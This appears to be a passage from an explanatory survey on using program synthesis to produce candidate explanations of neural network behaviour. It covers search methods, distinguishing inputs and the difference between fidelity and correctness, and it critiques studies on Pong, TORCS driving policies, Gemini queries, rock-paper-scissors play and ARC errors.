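# Program synthesis as a source of candidate explanations for neural network behaviour

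## What it means to explain a network with a program

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, which can be a logical formula, a sentence of English or a handful of examples. The procedure or model that proposes programs is called a synthesiser. In *Program Synthesis*, Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) trace the idea to constructive mathematics in 1932. They describe early systems that first proved that the specification could be met and then extracted the program from the proof. These systems needed a complete formal specification, which was often as hard to write as the program itself, so later researchers used examples instead. Microsoft Excel has included an example-based synthesiser, FlashFill, since 2013. It takes one or two cells that a user has reformatted by hand and finds a program to reformat the rest of the column.

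A neural network is also a kind of program, though nobody wrote it. It is a long chain of arithmetic containing from a few dozen to many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until the outputs are mostly right. Anyone who has the weights can run the network, but it is hard to understand how the network works by reading them.

Program synthesis can search for a readable program that agrees with a record of what the network does, or of the numbers it computes along the way. This record serves as the specification. Any program the search finds is a candidate program, meaning a proposed explanation that nobody has yet confirmed. Explanations in plain English are easier to produce, but they can be vague enough to survive almost any test. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) prefer code partly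 because a program, unlike a description in words, can replace a piece of the network to show what breaks.

### The parts of a synthesis problem

Gulwani and colleagues characterise a synthesiser by the constraints it accepts, the space of programs it searches and its search technique. Explaining a network also requires a rule for choosing among the programs that fit the constraints, and a check on the chosen program. As a toy example, suppose a network takes a list of numbers and returns a single number. Three runs give 3 for [3,1,2], 5 for [5,4] and 7 for [7].

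Those three pairs are the specification, and they constrain the program only weakly. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives the example of a user who wants the factorial function but supplies only factorial(6) = 720. An enormous number of functions return 720 for 6. If the user instead writes out 6 × (5 × (4 × (3 × (2 × 1)))), this is a trace, a record of the steps, and it leaves far fewer candidates. A researcher can get something like a trace from a network by recording every intermediate number. But the numbers are unlabelled, and working out what they represent is a good part of the work.

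A researcher can run a network on a million new inputs overnight, whereas a spreadsheet user has limited patience for questions about what they meant. Gulwani and colleagues note that an existing program is sometimes the best specification, for instance when a tool looks for a faster version of some code or tries to undo deliberate obfuscation. Although no one makes a network hard to read on purpose, explaining one is much like undoing obfuscation.

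The target language is the set of operations and rules the synthesiser can use to build candidates. *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints* (2025) says it is usually given as a context-free grammar, which is a list of rules for filling a blank with an operation that may contain further blanks, until no blanks remain. Solar-Lezama gives the example of a small language for lists. Its programs can do little more than sort a list, take a section of it, join two lists, call themselves on a shorter list, measure a length, find the first zero and add one to a number. If the only example is [1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8] turning into [8,7,6,5,4,3,2,1], the shortest program in this language that fits it will correctly reverse any list. In Python or Haskell, infinitely many programs would fit this example.

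A small language speeds up the search and also builds in some of the guess about what the program should be. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of the field, treats this restriction as the most fundamental technique for making synthesis from examples tractable, and Solar-Lezama advises picking a notation with enough expressiveness for the problem "but not much more". That advice is hard to follow for networks because nobody knows beforehand which operations a network relies on, whereas the designer of a spreadsheet tool knows roughly what its users want. If the language lacks one of those operations, the synthesiser finds either no program or a convoluted one that imitates the missing operation.

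Searching for a program is also difficult. With a fully general language and arbitrary constraints, the problem is undecidable, so no procedure can solve every case. Restricting the language helps, but the number of programs still grows exponentially with their size. According to Gulwani and colleagues, in 2017 a leading tool for finding shorter versions of existing code could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs, while rediscovering an expert's implementation of MD5, a standard hash function, would have required exploring a space of 10⁵⁹⁴³.

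Researchers search spaces of programs in several ways. Enumeration builds programs one after another, often from small to large, and tests each against the specification. Constraint solving turns the specification and a skeleton of the program into a logical formula, which a general-purpose solver then solves. Solar-Lezama compares the two on the equation 4n = 28, where an enumerator tries values until it reaches 7 and a symbolic method divides 28 by 4. *Program Synthesis with Best-First Bottom-Up Search* (2023) describes stochastic search as starting from one candidate and mutating it into others that might be closer to a solution. Gradient-based pruning starts with a large adjustable structure that contains many programs, uses gradients to tune a numerical weight on each part, as in network training, and removes the parts that matter little until one discrete program remains. A language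 model writes candidates from a prompt that summarises the evidence. Hayes and colleagues use this method, and their target language is roughly all of Python plus some libraries for numbers and text.

The choice of search method matters most when the search fails. Enumeration and constraint solving end once they have covered every program in the space, although, as *Neurosymbolic Models for Computer Graphics* (2023) points out, this can take an intractable amount of computing time. Stochastic search has no natural end. If an enumerator has tried every program of up to ten operations without finding a match, then no explanation that short exists in that language, which is a fact about the network. If a stochastic search or a language model finds no match, we learn only that this attempt failed.

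Often, too many programs fit the examples. Gulwani and colleagues estimate that FlashFill's language may contain millions of programs that turn "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", most of which overfit that single example. A synthesizer therefore needs a ranking rule to order the candidates, for example by putting shorter programs or closer fits first. It also needs a check, which tests the top-ranked program against evidence that wasn't used to choose it. Solar-Lezama similarly divides program synthesis into two problems: finding a program that matches the observations, and knowing that it is the one you were looking for. A spreadsheet user can look at the program's output and reject it if it is wrong, but checking an explanation of a network requires running the network further or examining its internals.

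### First element, maximum, or nine minus twice the length

The network in the earlier example returned 3 for [3,1,2], 5 for [5,4] and 7 for [7]. "Return the first element" fits these results, and so does "return the maximum". "Ignore the numbers and return nine minus twice the length of the list" also fits, since it gives 3, 5 and 7 for lists of length three, two and one. All three are consistent programs, meaning that they agree with every observation collected so far. Hardly anyone would take the one about lengths seriously, but the data don't count against it. The preference for the other two comes from a ranking rule, which is probably a good one in this case.

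The next step is to run the network on a new input. On [1,2] the three programs return 1, 2 and 5, so any output from the network will rule out at least two of them. This makes [1,2] a distinguishing input. In the notation of Gulwani and colleagues, if programs P₁ and P₂ both give the observed output oₖ on every example iₖ, a distinguishing input is a new input i for which P₁(i) ≠ P₂(i).

The largest number happened to come first in all three of the original lists. Lists in random order would have revealed the difference quickly. If a list holds n different numbers in random order, the first is the largest with probability 1/n, so the first-element program would agree with a maximum-finding network on half of all two-number lists and a tenth of all ten-number lists. On lists in descending order, it would always agree. How well a program fits a network therefore depends on the inputs used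 to test it, and the measured fit can change greatly when those inputs change.

If a network returns 2 for [1,2], it may be computing the maximum, but more than one program can do that. One program scans the list, keeping the largest number so far and replacing it whenever a larger one turns up. Another sorts the list in ascending order and takes the last element. Their intermediate steps differ, but they return the same answer on every list that has a maximum, so no input can distinguish them by their output. Ordinary programs could also be compared by running time. This doesn't help with a standard network, because it performs the same amount of arithmetic on every list of a given length, whatever it has learned to do.

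The target language can determine whether a synthesiser returns a sorting program or a scanning one, without any evidence of which the network uses. Solar-Lezama's list language contains a sorting operation but no operation that compares two numbers. A synthesiser that tries short programs first in that language will reach "sort, then take the last" well before it reaches a scan, which it would have to build by sorting two-element lists. It would return the sorting program even for a network that scans. With a language that has comparisons and a loop but no sort, it would return a scan for the same network.

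### Recurrent networks, transformers and attention heads

Finding out how the network gets its maximum requires looking inside it, and what can be examined there depends on its design.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a set of numbers, its hidden state, between items. At each step it uses the same weights to compute a new state from the old state and the current item, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), and it computes its output from the state. A scan for the maximum suits this design well because the hidden state would only have to hold the largest number so far. This makes the scan the better guess for a recurrent network, though it is still a guess.

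A transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) and updates all the lists together in each of a series of layers. Attention heads move information from one position in the sequence to another. Each layer has several heads. GPT-2-small, an early language model, has 144 in total, and the larger Llama-3B has 672.

For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions it can draw on. The weights in each set add up to one, and they fix how much each of those positions contributes to the update. In symbols, the head turns the current lists of numbers into a table of queries, Q, and a table of keys, K, and computes its attention matrix

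A = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)

where dₖ is the length of a single key and softmax is the function that converts a row of scores into positive weights with a sum of one. The entry in row i and column j gives how much position i draws on position j. In GPT-2 and the Llama models a position can draw only on itself and on what came before it. In BERT, a model whose training task is to fill in hidden words, it can draw on both sides.

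A transformer that finds the maximum of a list might well contain a head that attends almost entirely to the largest number. On [3,1,2], its attention pattern looks exactly like that of a head that always attends to the first position. Attention patterns can therefore be ambiguous in the same way as outputs, and it again takes an input like [1,2] to tell the two heads apart.

### Outputs, components, mechanisms

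Someone who offers a program as an explanation could be claiming any of several things, and evidence for one claim may not support another at all.

The claim could be that the program returns the same output as the network for every input. Agreement on tested inputs supports this, preferably on inputs the synthesiser never had. A program that scans and one that sorts do equally well by this standard, which is fine for someone who only wants to predict the network's output.

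The claim could also be about a single component, such as an attention head. Hayes and colleagues use programs that take text and predict the attention matrix a given head will produce on it. Even a perfect program of this kind could leave most of the model unexplained, because the matrix records only which positions the head draws on. Other weights determine what information the head takes from those positions, and later layers determine how that information is used. The head may also hardly matter, so Hayes and colleagues run a replacement test in which they substitute the program's matrix for the head's while the model is running and measure how much worse the model gets.

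The most demanding claim is about mechanism, the intermediate steps by which the network gets from input to output. At this level we can distinguish scanning from sorting, but only with an intervention, which is a deliberate change to a value inside the network, made to see its effect. Suppose a researcher has worked out where our recurrent network stores what it has read so far. She runs it on [5,4] and, just before the output, erases the 5 from the store. If the network keeps a sorted list, the 4 is still there and should be returned. If the network scans, it did not keep the 4 once it had stored the 5, so it has nothing sensible left to return. Finding the store in a real network, and erasing one number from it without disturbing anything else, may take more work than all the earlier steps.

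Geiger, Icard and Potts have developed a general version of this demand, called causal abstraction. Roughly, a simple model faithfully explains a network if changing a part of the model has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. This standard is hard to meet for a program found by searching over inputs and outputs, because such a search does not reward having the right parts.

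### Agreeing with the network and being right

All three claims are about the network as it is, including its mistakes. A program's fidelity is how often, or how closely, it agrees with the network, whether or not the network is right. Its correctness is how often it gives the right answer to the task. The two are easy to confuse because people usually know what they trained a network to do, and they think first of the program for that task.

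Suppose the list network returns the maximum on 90 per cent of some test set and something else on the rest, perhaps because it fails on long lists. The program "return the maximum" is then fully correct and has a fidelity of 90 per cent. Another program that is right on 90 per cent of the lists could have a fidelity as high as 100 per cent, if it makes the same mistakes as the network, or as low as 80 per cent, if it makes all its mistakes on lists that the network gets right. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence of agreement. People often want an explanation because of the network's mistakes, and a program that leaves those mistakes out cannot explain them.

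A public challenge from 2023 has this difficulty. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, released two small networks, an image classifier for handwritten digits and a one-layer transformer, and invited people to recover the program that had produced the labels in their training data. He told a reader that he had not guaranteed perfect accuracy even on the training data and did not believe that the networks had it. So a contestant could recover the labelling program exactly and still be wrong about the network wherever it had failed to learn that program. Casper's rules partly address this problem. Entrants could work out the labelling function by any means they liked, but to win they had to supply a mechanistic explanation and sufficient evidence for it.

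### Casper's argument about hypotheses

The challenge was part of a series of posts in which Casper criticized the direction of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out, step by step, how networks compute what they compute. He argued that the work consists of generating hypotheses about what a network is doing and then testing how well they explain its insides. He thought generating the hypotheses was the harder part. Testing might not be that difficult, and he had hopes for causal scrubbing, a 2022 method that replaces internal values that should make no difference if the hypothesis holds, then checks whether the network performs worse.

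His reason was that a hypothesis precise enough to test in this way is more or less a program. Deriving that program from the task, or from the network's inputs and outputs, is program synthesis or program induction (inferring a program from examples of its behaviour). Deriving it from the network's structure is much like translating between programming languages. Computer scientists have studied these problems for decades and know them to be hard. Synthesis and induction did not scale to large problems. Even translation between Python and Java was only partly automatic and relied on many hand-written rules, and language models had so far had limited success with it. Both are discrete languages that people can read, unlike a network's weights.

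Casper argued that interpretability researchers could overlook this because they studied small networks doing simple jobs. A person can think up the program for such a network unaided, so the researchers didn't face the hard half of the work. He thought explaining toy networks by hand was no more likely to help with real ones than writing toy programs by hand was to advance program synthesis. For interpretability to be of much practical use, he argued, someone had to automate the generation of hypotheses. He was also wary of removing every part of a network that a task doesn't need and calling the remainder the mechanism, as a shortcut to an explanation. Ramanujan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that deleting weights alone can make a randomly initialised network perform a task, so a subnetwork that does a job in isolation may not do that job inside the whole network.

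One commenter thought it possible but "far from obvious" that interpretability requires program synthesis, and considered it much too strong to accuse the field of reinventing existing work. The commenter argued that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can prove useful in ways nobody predicts, and that solutions to many toy problems in science have led to theories that helped with real ones. Casper accepted that this was plausible in general, but found it a little hand-wavy and doubted that it showed any particular benefit for safety. He replied that toy problems in this area are an easier kind of problem because a human can supply the program, and that work on them should at some point lead to competitive engineering. He saw no clear trend toward that in six years of research on circuits (small groups of connected units inside a network).

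Another reader asked Casper why he had left out the reverse engineering of compiled software, a comparison that interpretability researchers had been using and writing about. Casper answered that these writings drew an analogy but provided no methods. He had in mind automated procedures that already existed elsewhere for extracting decision trees from networks, distilling networks into programs in small special-purpose languages, and translating them into symbolic graphs. The reader thought it too early to judge, since the writings were only a year old. Casper admitted that the automated procedures hadn't scaled to many practical problems either, which weakens his case.

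A later commenter raised a different doubt, asking whether any explanatory model could be described as a synthesised program, since equations that predict the movement of the stars or the rate of a chemical reaction can also be written as instructions. If so, it isn't much of a discovery that interpretability is program synthesis. The same commenter still thought it fair to call such models programs, and said the real skill lies in finding a language rich enough to describe the phenomenon and still fit for predicting it. That seems about right, and it suggests when Casper's comparison is informative. Calling an equation for planetary motion a program changes nothing about astronomy. But once a researcher has fixed a specification, a target language and a search method, the results of the synthesis literature apply, including the exponential growth of the search space and the existence of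 many programs that fit the same specification.

The argument that automation is needed has held up fairly well since 2023. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a system that converts a small recurrent network into a finite state machine (a device with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them) and then into Python, without a person supplying the hypothesis. Hayes and colleagues got one program for each of 1,664 attention heads in four models by having a commercial language model write fewer than 4,000 candidates, at a cost of about $150. The first result covers small networks and the second covers single components, and some of the programs fit badly, but researchers no longer have to think up each candidate themselves.

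The guess that testing hypotheses would be easier than generating them now looks less certain. In a November 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) said that AI models will already carry out interpretability research when told to, and that the bottleneck is reviewing and trusting the results. He was presenting a system that checks whether an automated investigation followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings generalise. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one talk about work in progress by someone with a checking system to present. But the list example also suggests that testing is the harder part, because anyone can come up with "scan" and "sort" in a few seconds, while telling them apart requires finding one stored number inside a network and erasing it cleanly. Casper's chief worry, however, was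 a harmful behaviour in a highly capable system that works in a way no person could have thought up in advance. Programs for single attention heads don't show that anyone can generate the right hypothesis for such a behaviour.

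## Programs fitted to inputs and outputs alone

Outsiders can only send inputs to many networks and read the outputs, because the companies that run them keep the weights private. Fitting a program to those outputs can't show which algorithm the network uses, such as scanning or sorting, but it works the same way whatever the network's internal structure. Researchers have tried it on classifiers, on networks that play games or drive simulated cars, and recently on language models.

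### One prediction at a time

A program that imitates a classifier on every possible input might have to be very long. Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016), in *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, proposed explaining a single prediction instead. They start from one input, such as the record of one hospital patient, and make many copies with random changes. They run the classifier on every copy, then search for a short program that gives the same answers, with more weight on the copies that most resemble the original. In symbols, the program they want is

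p̂ = argmin over p in P of [ L(f, p, Z, Πₓ) + Ω(p) ]

where f is the classifier, which answers 0 or 1, x is the original input, Z is the set of altered copies and Πₓ holds the weights for resemblance to x. P contains every program in the target language that takes such an input and returns 0 or 1. The loss L is large when p and f disagree, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

Their prototype uses the negative of the weighted F1 score as the loss. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the program outputs 1 for most of the cases that the classifier marks 1 and for few others. The penalty is zero for a program with fewer than eight nodes and infinite for anything larger, so a three-node program is not favoured over a seven-node one for being shorter. A node is one operation, feature or number, so "smoker and age ≥ 50" has five.

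The target language has the input's features, numbers, basic arithmetic, logical operators and if-then-else, but no loops or variables. It can express a small decision tree, a linear formula, a list of rules, or a mixture of these, which was much of the appeal of using programs. The search method is simulated annealing, a form of stochastic search. Each random change adds nodes to the expression, removes some, or replaces one with another. The search keeps changes that lower the total and some that raise it, but it keeps fewer of the latter as a parameter called the temperature falls. Accepting some worse expressions early on helps the search escape local minima.

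Singh and colleagues tried the prototype on a decision tree, a random forest and a logistic regression, using census and hospital readmission records. None of these classifiers is a neural network, although the procedure would run on one unchanged. Anyone can read a small decision tree and compare it with the program. In the hospital example, the program nearly matched the tree but didn't check whether the patient was alive. The paper shows a handful of such examples and no user study, so it doesn't establish that the programs help anyone.

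Testing programs only on inputs close to one example can also hide differences between them. If we change each number in [3,1,2] by a few tenths, the first element is still the largest, so "return the first element" and "return the maximum" fit every changed list equally well. Either is a fair summary of the behaviour near [3,1,2], but they return different values for [1,2], so at least one must be wrong there.

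### One game of Pong

In *Explaining Transition Systems through Program Induction*, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2017) recorded a single game of Atari Pong played by a network trained with reinforcement learning. They worked only from this recording and did not query the network. A ready-made detector turned each frame into the positions of the ball and the two paddles. Their synthesiser, the π-machine, then searched for a short program that computed the recorded moves from those positions, using only addition, subtraction and scaling.

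The search starts from an empty program and ranks candidates by C + L, where L is the total difference between the program's moves and the recorded ones. C is ten times the depth of the program, plus five times the number of adjustable constants, plus the number of variables. In each round, the π-machine takes the candidate with the lowest C + L so far and uses gradients to find the constant or variable to which the error is most sensitive. It tries every replacement of that item with a small function call that it can make, and tunes the constants in each new version. It reached its best program for Pong after 38 rounds of about three seconds each.

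The second-best program moves the paddle in proportion to the vertical gap between paddle and ball. The best one is almost the same, but multiplies the paddle's position by a slightly larger number than the ball's. Penkov and Ramamoorthy interpreted this as damping, and concluded that the network had learned the dynamics of controlling a paddle. One coefficient is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the same formula could describe a paddle that comes to rest slightly off the height of the ball. If the program computes a × ball − b × paddle, with b a little larger than a, its output is zero when the paddle's position is a/b times the ball's.

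The program also played Pong itself, averaging 11.1 points over 100 games, against 18.9 for a well-trained network and 9.3 for a human. The paper attributes the gap between the program and the network to the detector, which misses some of what the network picks up from the screen. That may be right, but the program's language has three operations, which could also explain the gap. The score measures how well the program plays, not how often it chooses the same moves as the network.

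### From a racing network to a control program

A recording of a network's behaviour has a more basic weakness. When an imperfect copy of the network takes control, it will sooner or later reach a situation that the network never encountered, and the recording doesn't show what the network would do there. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by querying the network for more outputs.

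Their network drove a car in TORCS, a racing simulator, using readings from 29 sensors to set the acceleration and steering. They wanted a short program that could serve as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that turns what an agent has observed into its next action. They gave the synthesiser a template built around the PID controller, a standard control engineering method. A PID controller compares a reading with a target and adds three terms, which are proportional to the present error, the error accumulated over the recent past, and how fast the reading is changing. The template left blanks for the choice of sensors, the constants, and the conditions for switching between controllers.

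One of the programs they found sets the acceleration. If r is the sensor reading for engine speed, it computes

acceleration = 3.97(τ − rₜ) + 0.01 Σ(τ − r) + 48.79(rₜ₋₁ − rₜ)

where the sum runs over the last five readings. The target τ is 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the centre line (in the simulator's units) and 0.40 otherwise. In words, the program tries to hold the engine at a steady speed, slightly higher when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. It ignores 27 of the 29 sensors.

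To find such a program, the procedure first has the network drive one lap and records its observations and actions. It builds a pool of programs that imitate the recording, races them, and starts from the one that earns the most reward. Then it repeats a cycle. The current program drives a lap, the procedure runs the network on every observation from that lap, and the network's answers join the record. Next comes a local search. The procedure lists programs similar in structure to the current one, shorter ones first, and tunes the constants in each. It keeps the program e with the smallest distance

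d = Σ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖

where h runs over all the recorded histories of observations, e(h) is the program's action and N(h) is the network's. The cycle ends when the reward stops improving.

The network serves as an oracle that can be queried on any input. If a half-finished steering program heads for a wall, the network can supply an action for that situation, even though it would never have steered there itself, and the next program can copy that action. When Verma and colleagues left out either this step or the template, twelve hours of search produced no program that could finish a race. Without the network to guide it, the search found a program that lapped the easier of two tracks in 2:07, but none for the harder one. The full method produced programs that lapped the two tracks in 1:01 and 2:38, compared with 0:54 and 1:49 for the network.

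### When the program drives better than the network

Verma and colleagues then tested the network and the program on four tracks that neither had been trained on. The network crashed on all of them, and the program finished all of them. They counted this in the program's favour, which is right if the goal is to get a car round a track. But it counts against the program as an explanation of the network, since a faithful copy would have crashed too.

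The network and the program also differ on the training tracks. Jerkier driving gives a higher standard deviation of the steering actions, which on the easier track was 0.60 for the network and 0.13 for the program. When the researchers made the sensors for engine speed and track position fail half the time, the network drove 21 metres before crashing and the program nearly two kilometres. They also proved that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last six readings, the program's acceleration cannot jump by more than 0.49 from one step to the next. The proof covers only the program, because the network was too large for the verification tools of the time.

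This is consistent with the aims of Verma and colleagues, who say that they use the network only to guide the search towards a high reward, and that matching it perfectly is not the goal. They describe the program as a replacement for the network. The formula for acceleration therefore describes exactly how the replacement works, but is at best weak evidence of how the network works.

One might still hope that the program transfers to new tracks because it has captured the network's real strategy and dropped the noise. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, tested a duller possibility, that the program gets round new corners because it drives more slowly. They trained new networks with the reward

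βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. The original experiments had β = 1. Setting β to 0.5 halves the reward for speed along the track and leaves the penalties as they were. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to finish the easier training track under this reward, and 4 of 15 the harder one, but most of those also managed the unseen tracks.

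| Track | Original network | Program | Cautious networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 0:54 | 1:01 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 | crashed at 1,608 m | 1:40 | 1:48 (76% finished) |
| E-Road | crashed at 1,902 m | 1:51 | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 1:49 | 2:38 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | crashed at 1,688 m | 3:16 | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen | crashed at 3,232 m | 3:19 | 2:46 (all finished) |

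The lap times for the original network and the program come from Verma and colleagues, those for the cautious networks come from Rajabpour and colleagues, and the percentages refer to networks that had mastered the training track. A cautious network transfers about as well as the program does, so the program's success on new tracks is not evidence that it distilled anything from the original network. Lap times are also an imprecise measure. The follow-up paper *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that TORCS is not deterministic even with a fixed random seed. Measuring fidelity would require comparing the actions of the program and the original network on the same observations.

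The method in that follow-up also trains the network to stay close to what the programming language can express. This should make the program match the network more closely, but partly by changing the network. A network trained this way is easier to explain, which is useful to someone who can still choose what to train, but the method doesn't help explain a network that already exists.

Some newer work on distilling policies does report agreement. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) describes a transformer that reads a simulated creature's recorded observations and actions and writes a short formula for its policy. One formula amounts to "go where there is most grass, provided there is more of it than your age" (with age on a suitable scale). It agreed with the creature's network on about 99 per cent of 512 random observations. The observations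 a creature meets during its simulated life aren't random, however, and agreement on those could be higher or lower. Verma and colleagues had to collect new laps for the same reason.

A formula like that looks readable, but it is hard to say how readable without asking people. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) still uses measurements of the programs as stand-ins for human readers, nine years after Singh and colleagues postponed their user study. One measurement estimates how hard it would be to work out the policy's action by hand, and another estimates how hard it would be to read the whole policy.

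Language models can now write control programs without a network to copy. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), coding agents read the source code of a simulated environment, write a policy directly and refine it by trying it out. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) also searches for policies written as programs. Someone who only wants a readable control program may not need distillation, since there is no longer a network whose behaviour needs explaining.

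### Eleven hidden programs and two rules for Gemini

Outsiders can usually only query language models. In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, an undated student project for a Stanford course, Tey and Jiang tried to recover Python programs from such queries. Nobody knows the right program for a language model, so they began with 11 programs of their own, including FizzBuzz and a triangle classifier. They hid the code and replaced revealing labels with meaningless ones.

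In the easier version of the task, a small code-writing model gets 100 input-output pairs and must write a function that fits them. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to how many pairs its attempts get right. The mean pass rate on fresh inputs was 0.91, against 0.64 for the same model without this training. Five programs had perfect scores. The worst, a grade calculator, scored 0.52 because some of its boundaries were wrong, for instance 90 instead of 93, although its nested conditions had the right structure.

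The figure of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because Tey and Jiang scored the model on the same 11 programs it was trained on, with only the test inputs new. That is acceptable if we treat training as a search for those particular programs, but the figure is little evidence of how the model would do on others. Tey and Jiang also report each program's score at whichever training step was best, and picking the best of many scores tends to favour those that were high by chance.

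In the harder version a larger model chooses its own queries, sees the answers and revises its program over at most five turns. Here the 96 training programs were separate from the 11 test programs. Training raised the mean pass rate from 0.28 to 0.61, and the trained agent more often tried revealing inputs such as zero, −1 and the empty list. Again the score is for the best turn. Tey and Jiang attribute the drop from 0.91 to 0.61 to the difficulty of choosing inputs. That is probably part of it, but the harder version also used a different model and test programs that it had not trained on, so the comparison can't say how large a part. (Choosing queries well is a subject of its own, and for some kinds of program there are algorithms with guarantees.)

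They then fitted programs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two tasks. In one, the input was a house's cost, floor area and distance from a school, and the output was whether to buy it. The fitted program outputs yes if the cost is below 150,000, the area is above 1,000 and the distance is above 0.2. It matched Gemini on 87 per cent of held-out cases. In the other, they prompted Gemini to pick its favourite of two numbers, and the program "return the second number" matched it 72 per cent of the time. With 100 test cases for each rule, those percentages could easily be off by seven to nine points.

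How impressive the 87 per cent is depends on how often Gemini answered no. If it rejected 85 houses in 100, a program that always answers no would score 85 per cent, and the three conditions would add only two percentage points. Tey and Jiang don't report that baseline. It is also unclear why Gemini would be more likely to accept houses further from the school. That may be a real pattern in its answers, or the condition may be in the program only because it happened to fit a few cases in the sample.

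Language models often give different answers to the same question, but the favourite-number results don't show how often Gemini does. Suppose Gemini picks the second number at random 72 per cent of the time, whatever the numbers are. Then no program with fixed answers can do better than "return the second number", which matches 72 per cent of the answers. If instead Gemini always gives the same answer to the same pair, the remaining 28 per cent must follow some rule that the program lacks, perhaps one that favours sevens. Asking every question twice would help to distinguish these cases, because the two answers would agree only about 60 per cent of the time (0.72² + 0.28²) in the first case and always in the second. Tey and Jiang say the program reveals a recency bias. This may well be true, but the bias could explain most of Gemini's choices or be a side effect of something else.

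### Rock-paper-scissors

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of what the student project lacks. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple bots. They collected 90,000 choices from each model and compared them with existing data from 411 people who played the same bots.

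Wang and colleagues use AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites programs to improve a score. It starts from a program that plays each move with probability one third. At each step the language model receives a parent program and some earlier attempts with their scores, and proposes a change. Gradient descent then tunes the constants. The programs return a probability for every move, so real unpredictability in a player's moves does not count as an error. The score rewards good predictions on held-out data and code that is easy to follow. Wang and colleagues analyse the simplest of the programs that predict almost equally well.

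The programs were compared with three other predictors: random play, a formula from behavioural game theory, and a recurrent network trained on the same games. The recurrent network is the most useful comparison because it gives a rough idea of how much of the behaviour can be predicted from the record. The programs did about as well as the recurrent network for humans and GPT OSS 120B, and better for the other three models, so this flexible black box didn't capture what the programs left unexplained either. The programs also beat the game-theory formula on every dataset.

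All the programs learn which moves have worked and keep a tally of the opponent's moves. The programs for humans and GPT OSS 120B count how often the opponent has played each move. The Gemini programs count moves separately according to the previous move, in a three-by-three table, and the GPT 5.1 program has a table of 27 entries. Against an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors, a simple count shows all three as equally common, while a larger table captures the cycle within a few rounds. Gemini and GPT 5.1 did win more often than people did.

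Some of these structural differences have better support than others. The program for humans predicted the language models significantly worse than their own programs did, and the reverse was also true. But the programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 predicted one another's play almost equally well once their constants had been refitted, so it would be rash to conclude that GPT 5.1 keeps a bigger table than Gemini. Wang and colleagues call their programs hypotheses and do not claim that they describe how the models decide. They suggest looking inside the models for something that corresponds to the tally.

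### Programs for wrong answers

Most of these studies fit a program to all of a network's outputs, right or wrong. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) fits programs only to mistakes. It uses ARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver applies the rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to paint every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. People's most common wrong answer fits a program that paints the rightmost shape red, which works on the first two examples but fails on the third.

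LeGris and colleagues give a language model the correct program for a puzzle and one wrong answer, and ask it to change a few lines so that the program produces that answer. They keep an edited program only if running it gives exactly that answer. The method found matching programs for 51.5 per cent of the errors they analysed from Qwen3.5-27B, an open reasoning model, and for between 54 and 63 per cent of those from GPT-OSS-120B, depending on how much reasoning they allowed it.

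The programs behind the errors tend to be shorter than the correct ones, as if the models had applied a simpler rule. The procedure could produce this effect, because its edits can shorten a program but never lengthen it. As a control, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure with correct answers in place of wrong ones. The error programs were still shorter than the controls, by 12 per cent for Qwen and by up to 29 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B at its lowest effort. The general finding about simplification is therefore more convincing than any individual program.

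Each program has to reproduce only one answer. Because the answer is a whole grid, a chance match is less likely than with a yes-or-no answer, but often more than one program reproduces it. For GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 355 wrong answers yielded 944 programs. Starting from the correct program also assumes that the model had nearly the right idea. The method would still assign a variant of the correct program to a model that reached the same grid in a quite different way.

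The language model may have missed programs that match some of the errors for which it found none. LeGris and colleagues estimated how often this happens by trying every possible single-line change, more than 16 million in all, on the human data. With 15 attempts per answer, the language model recovered 89 per cent of the matching programs that this search had found. Exhaustive search is infeasible for programs that need changes to several lines, and nobody knows how many of those the language model misses.

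## Finite automata learned by questioning recurrent networks

Tey and Jiang had to train a language model to choose revealing inputs, and they could not tell when it had chosen enough. If the programs are restricted to finite automata, an algorithm from 1987 chooses the inputs itself and is guaranteed to find the right program, provided that something can answer two kinds of question. Finite automata suit recurrent networks well because both carry a state from one item of a sequence to the next.

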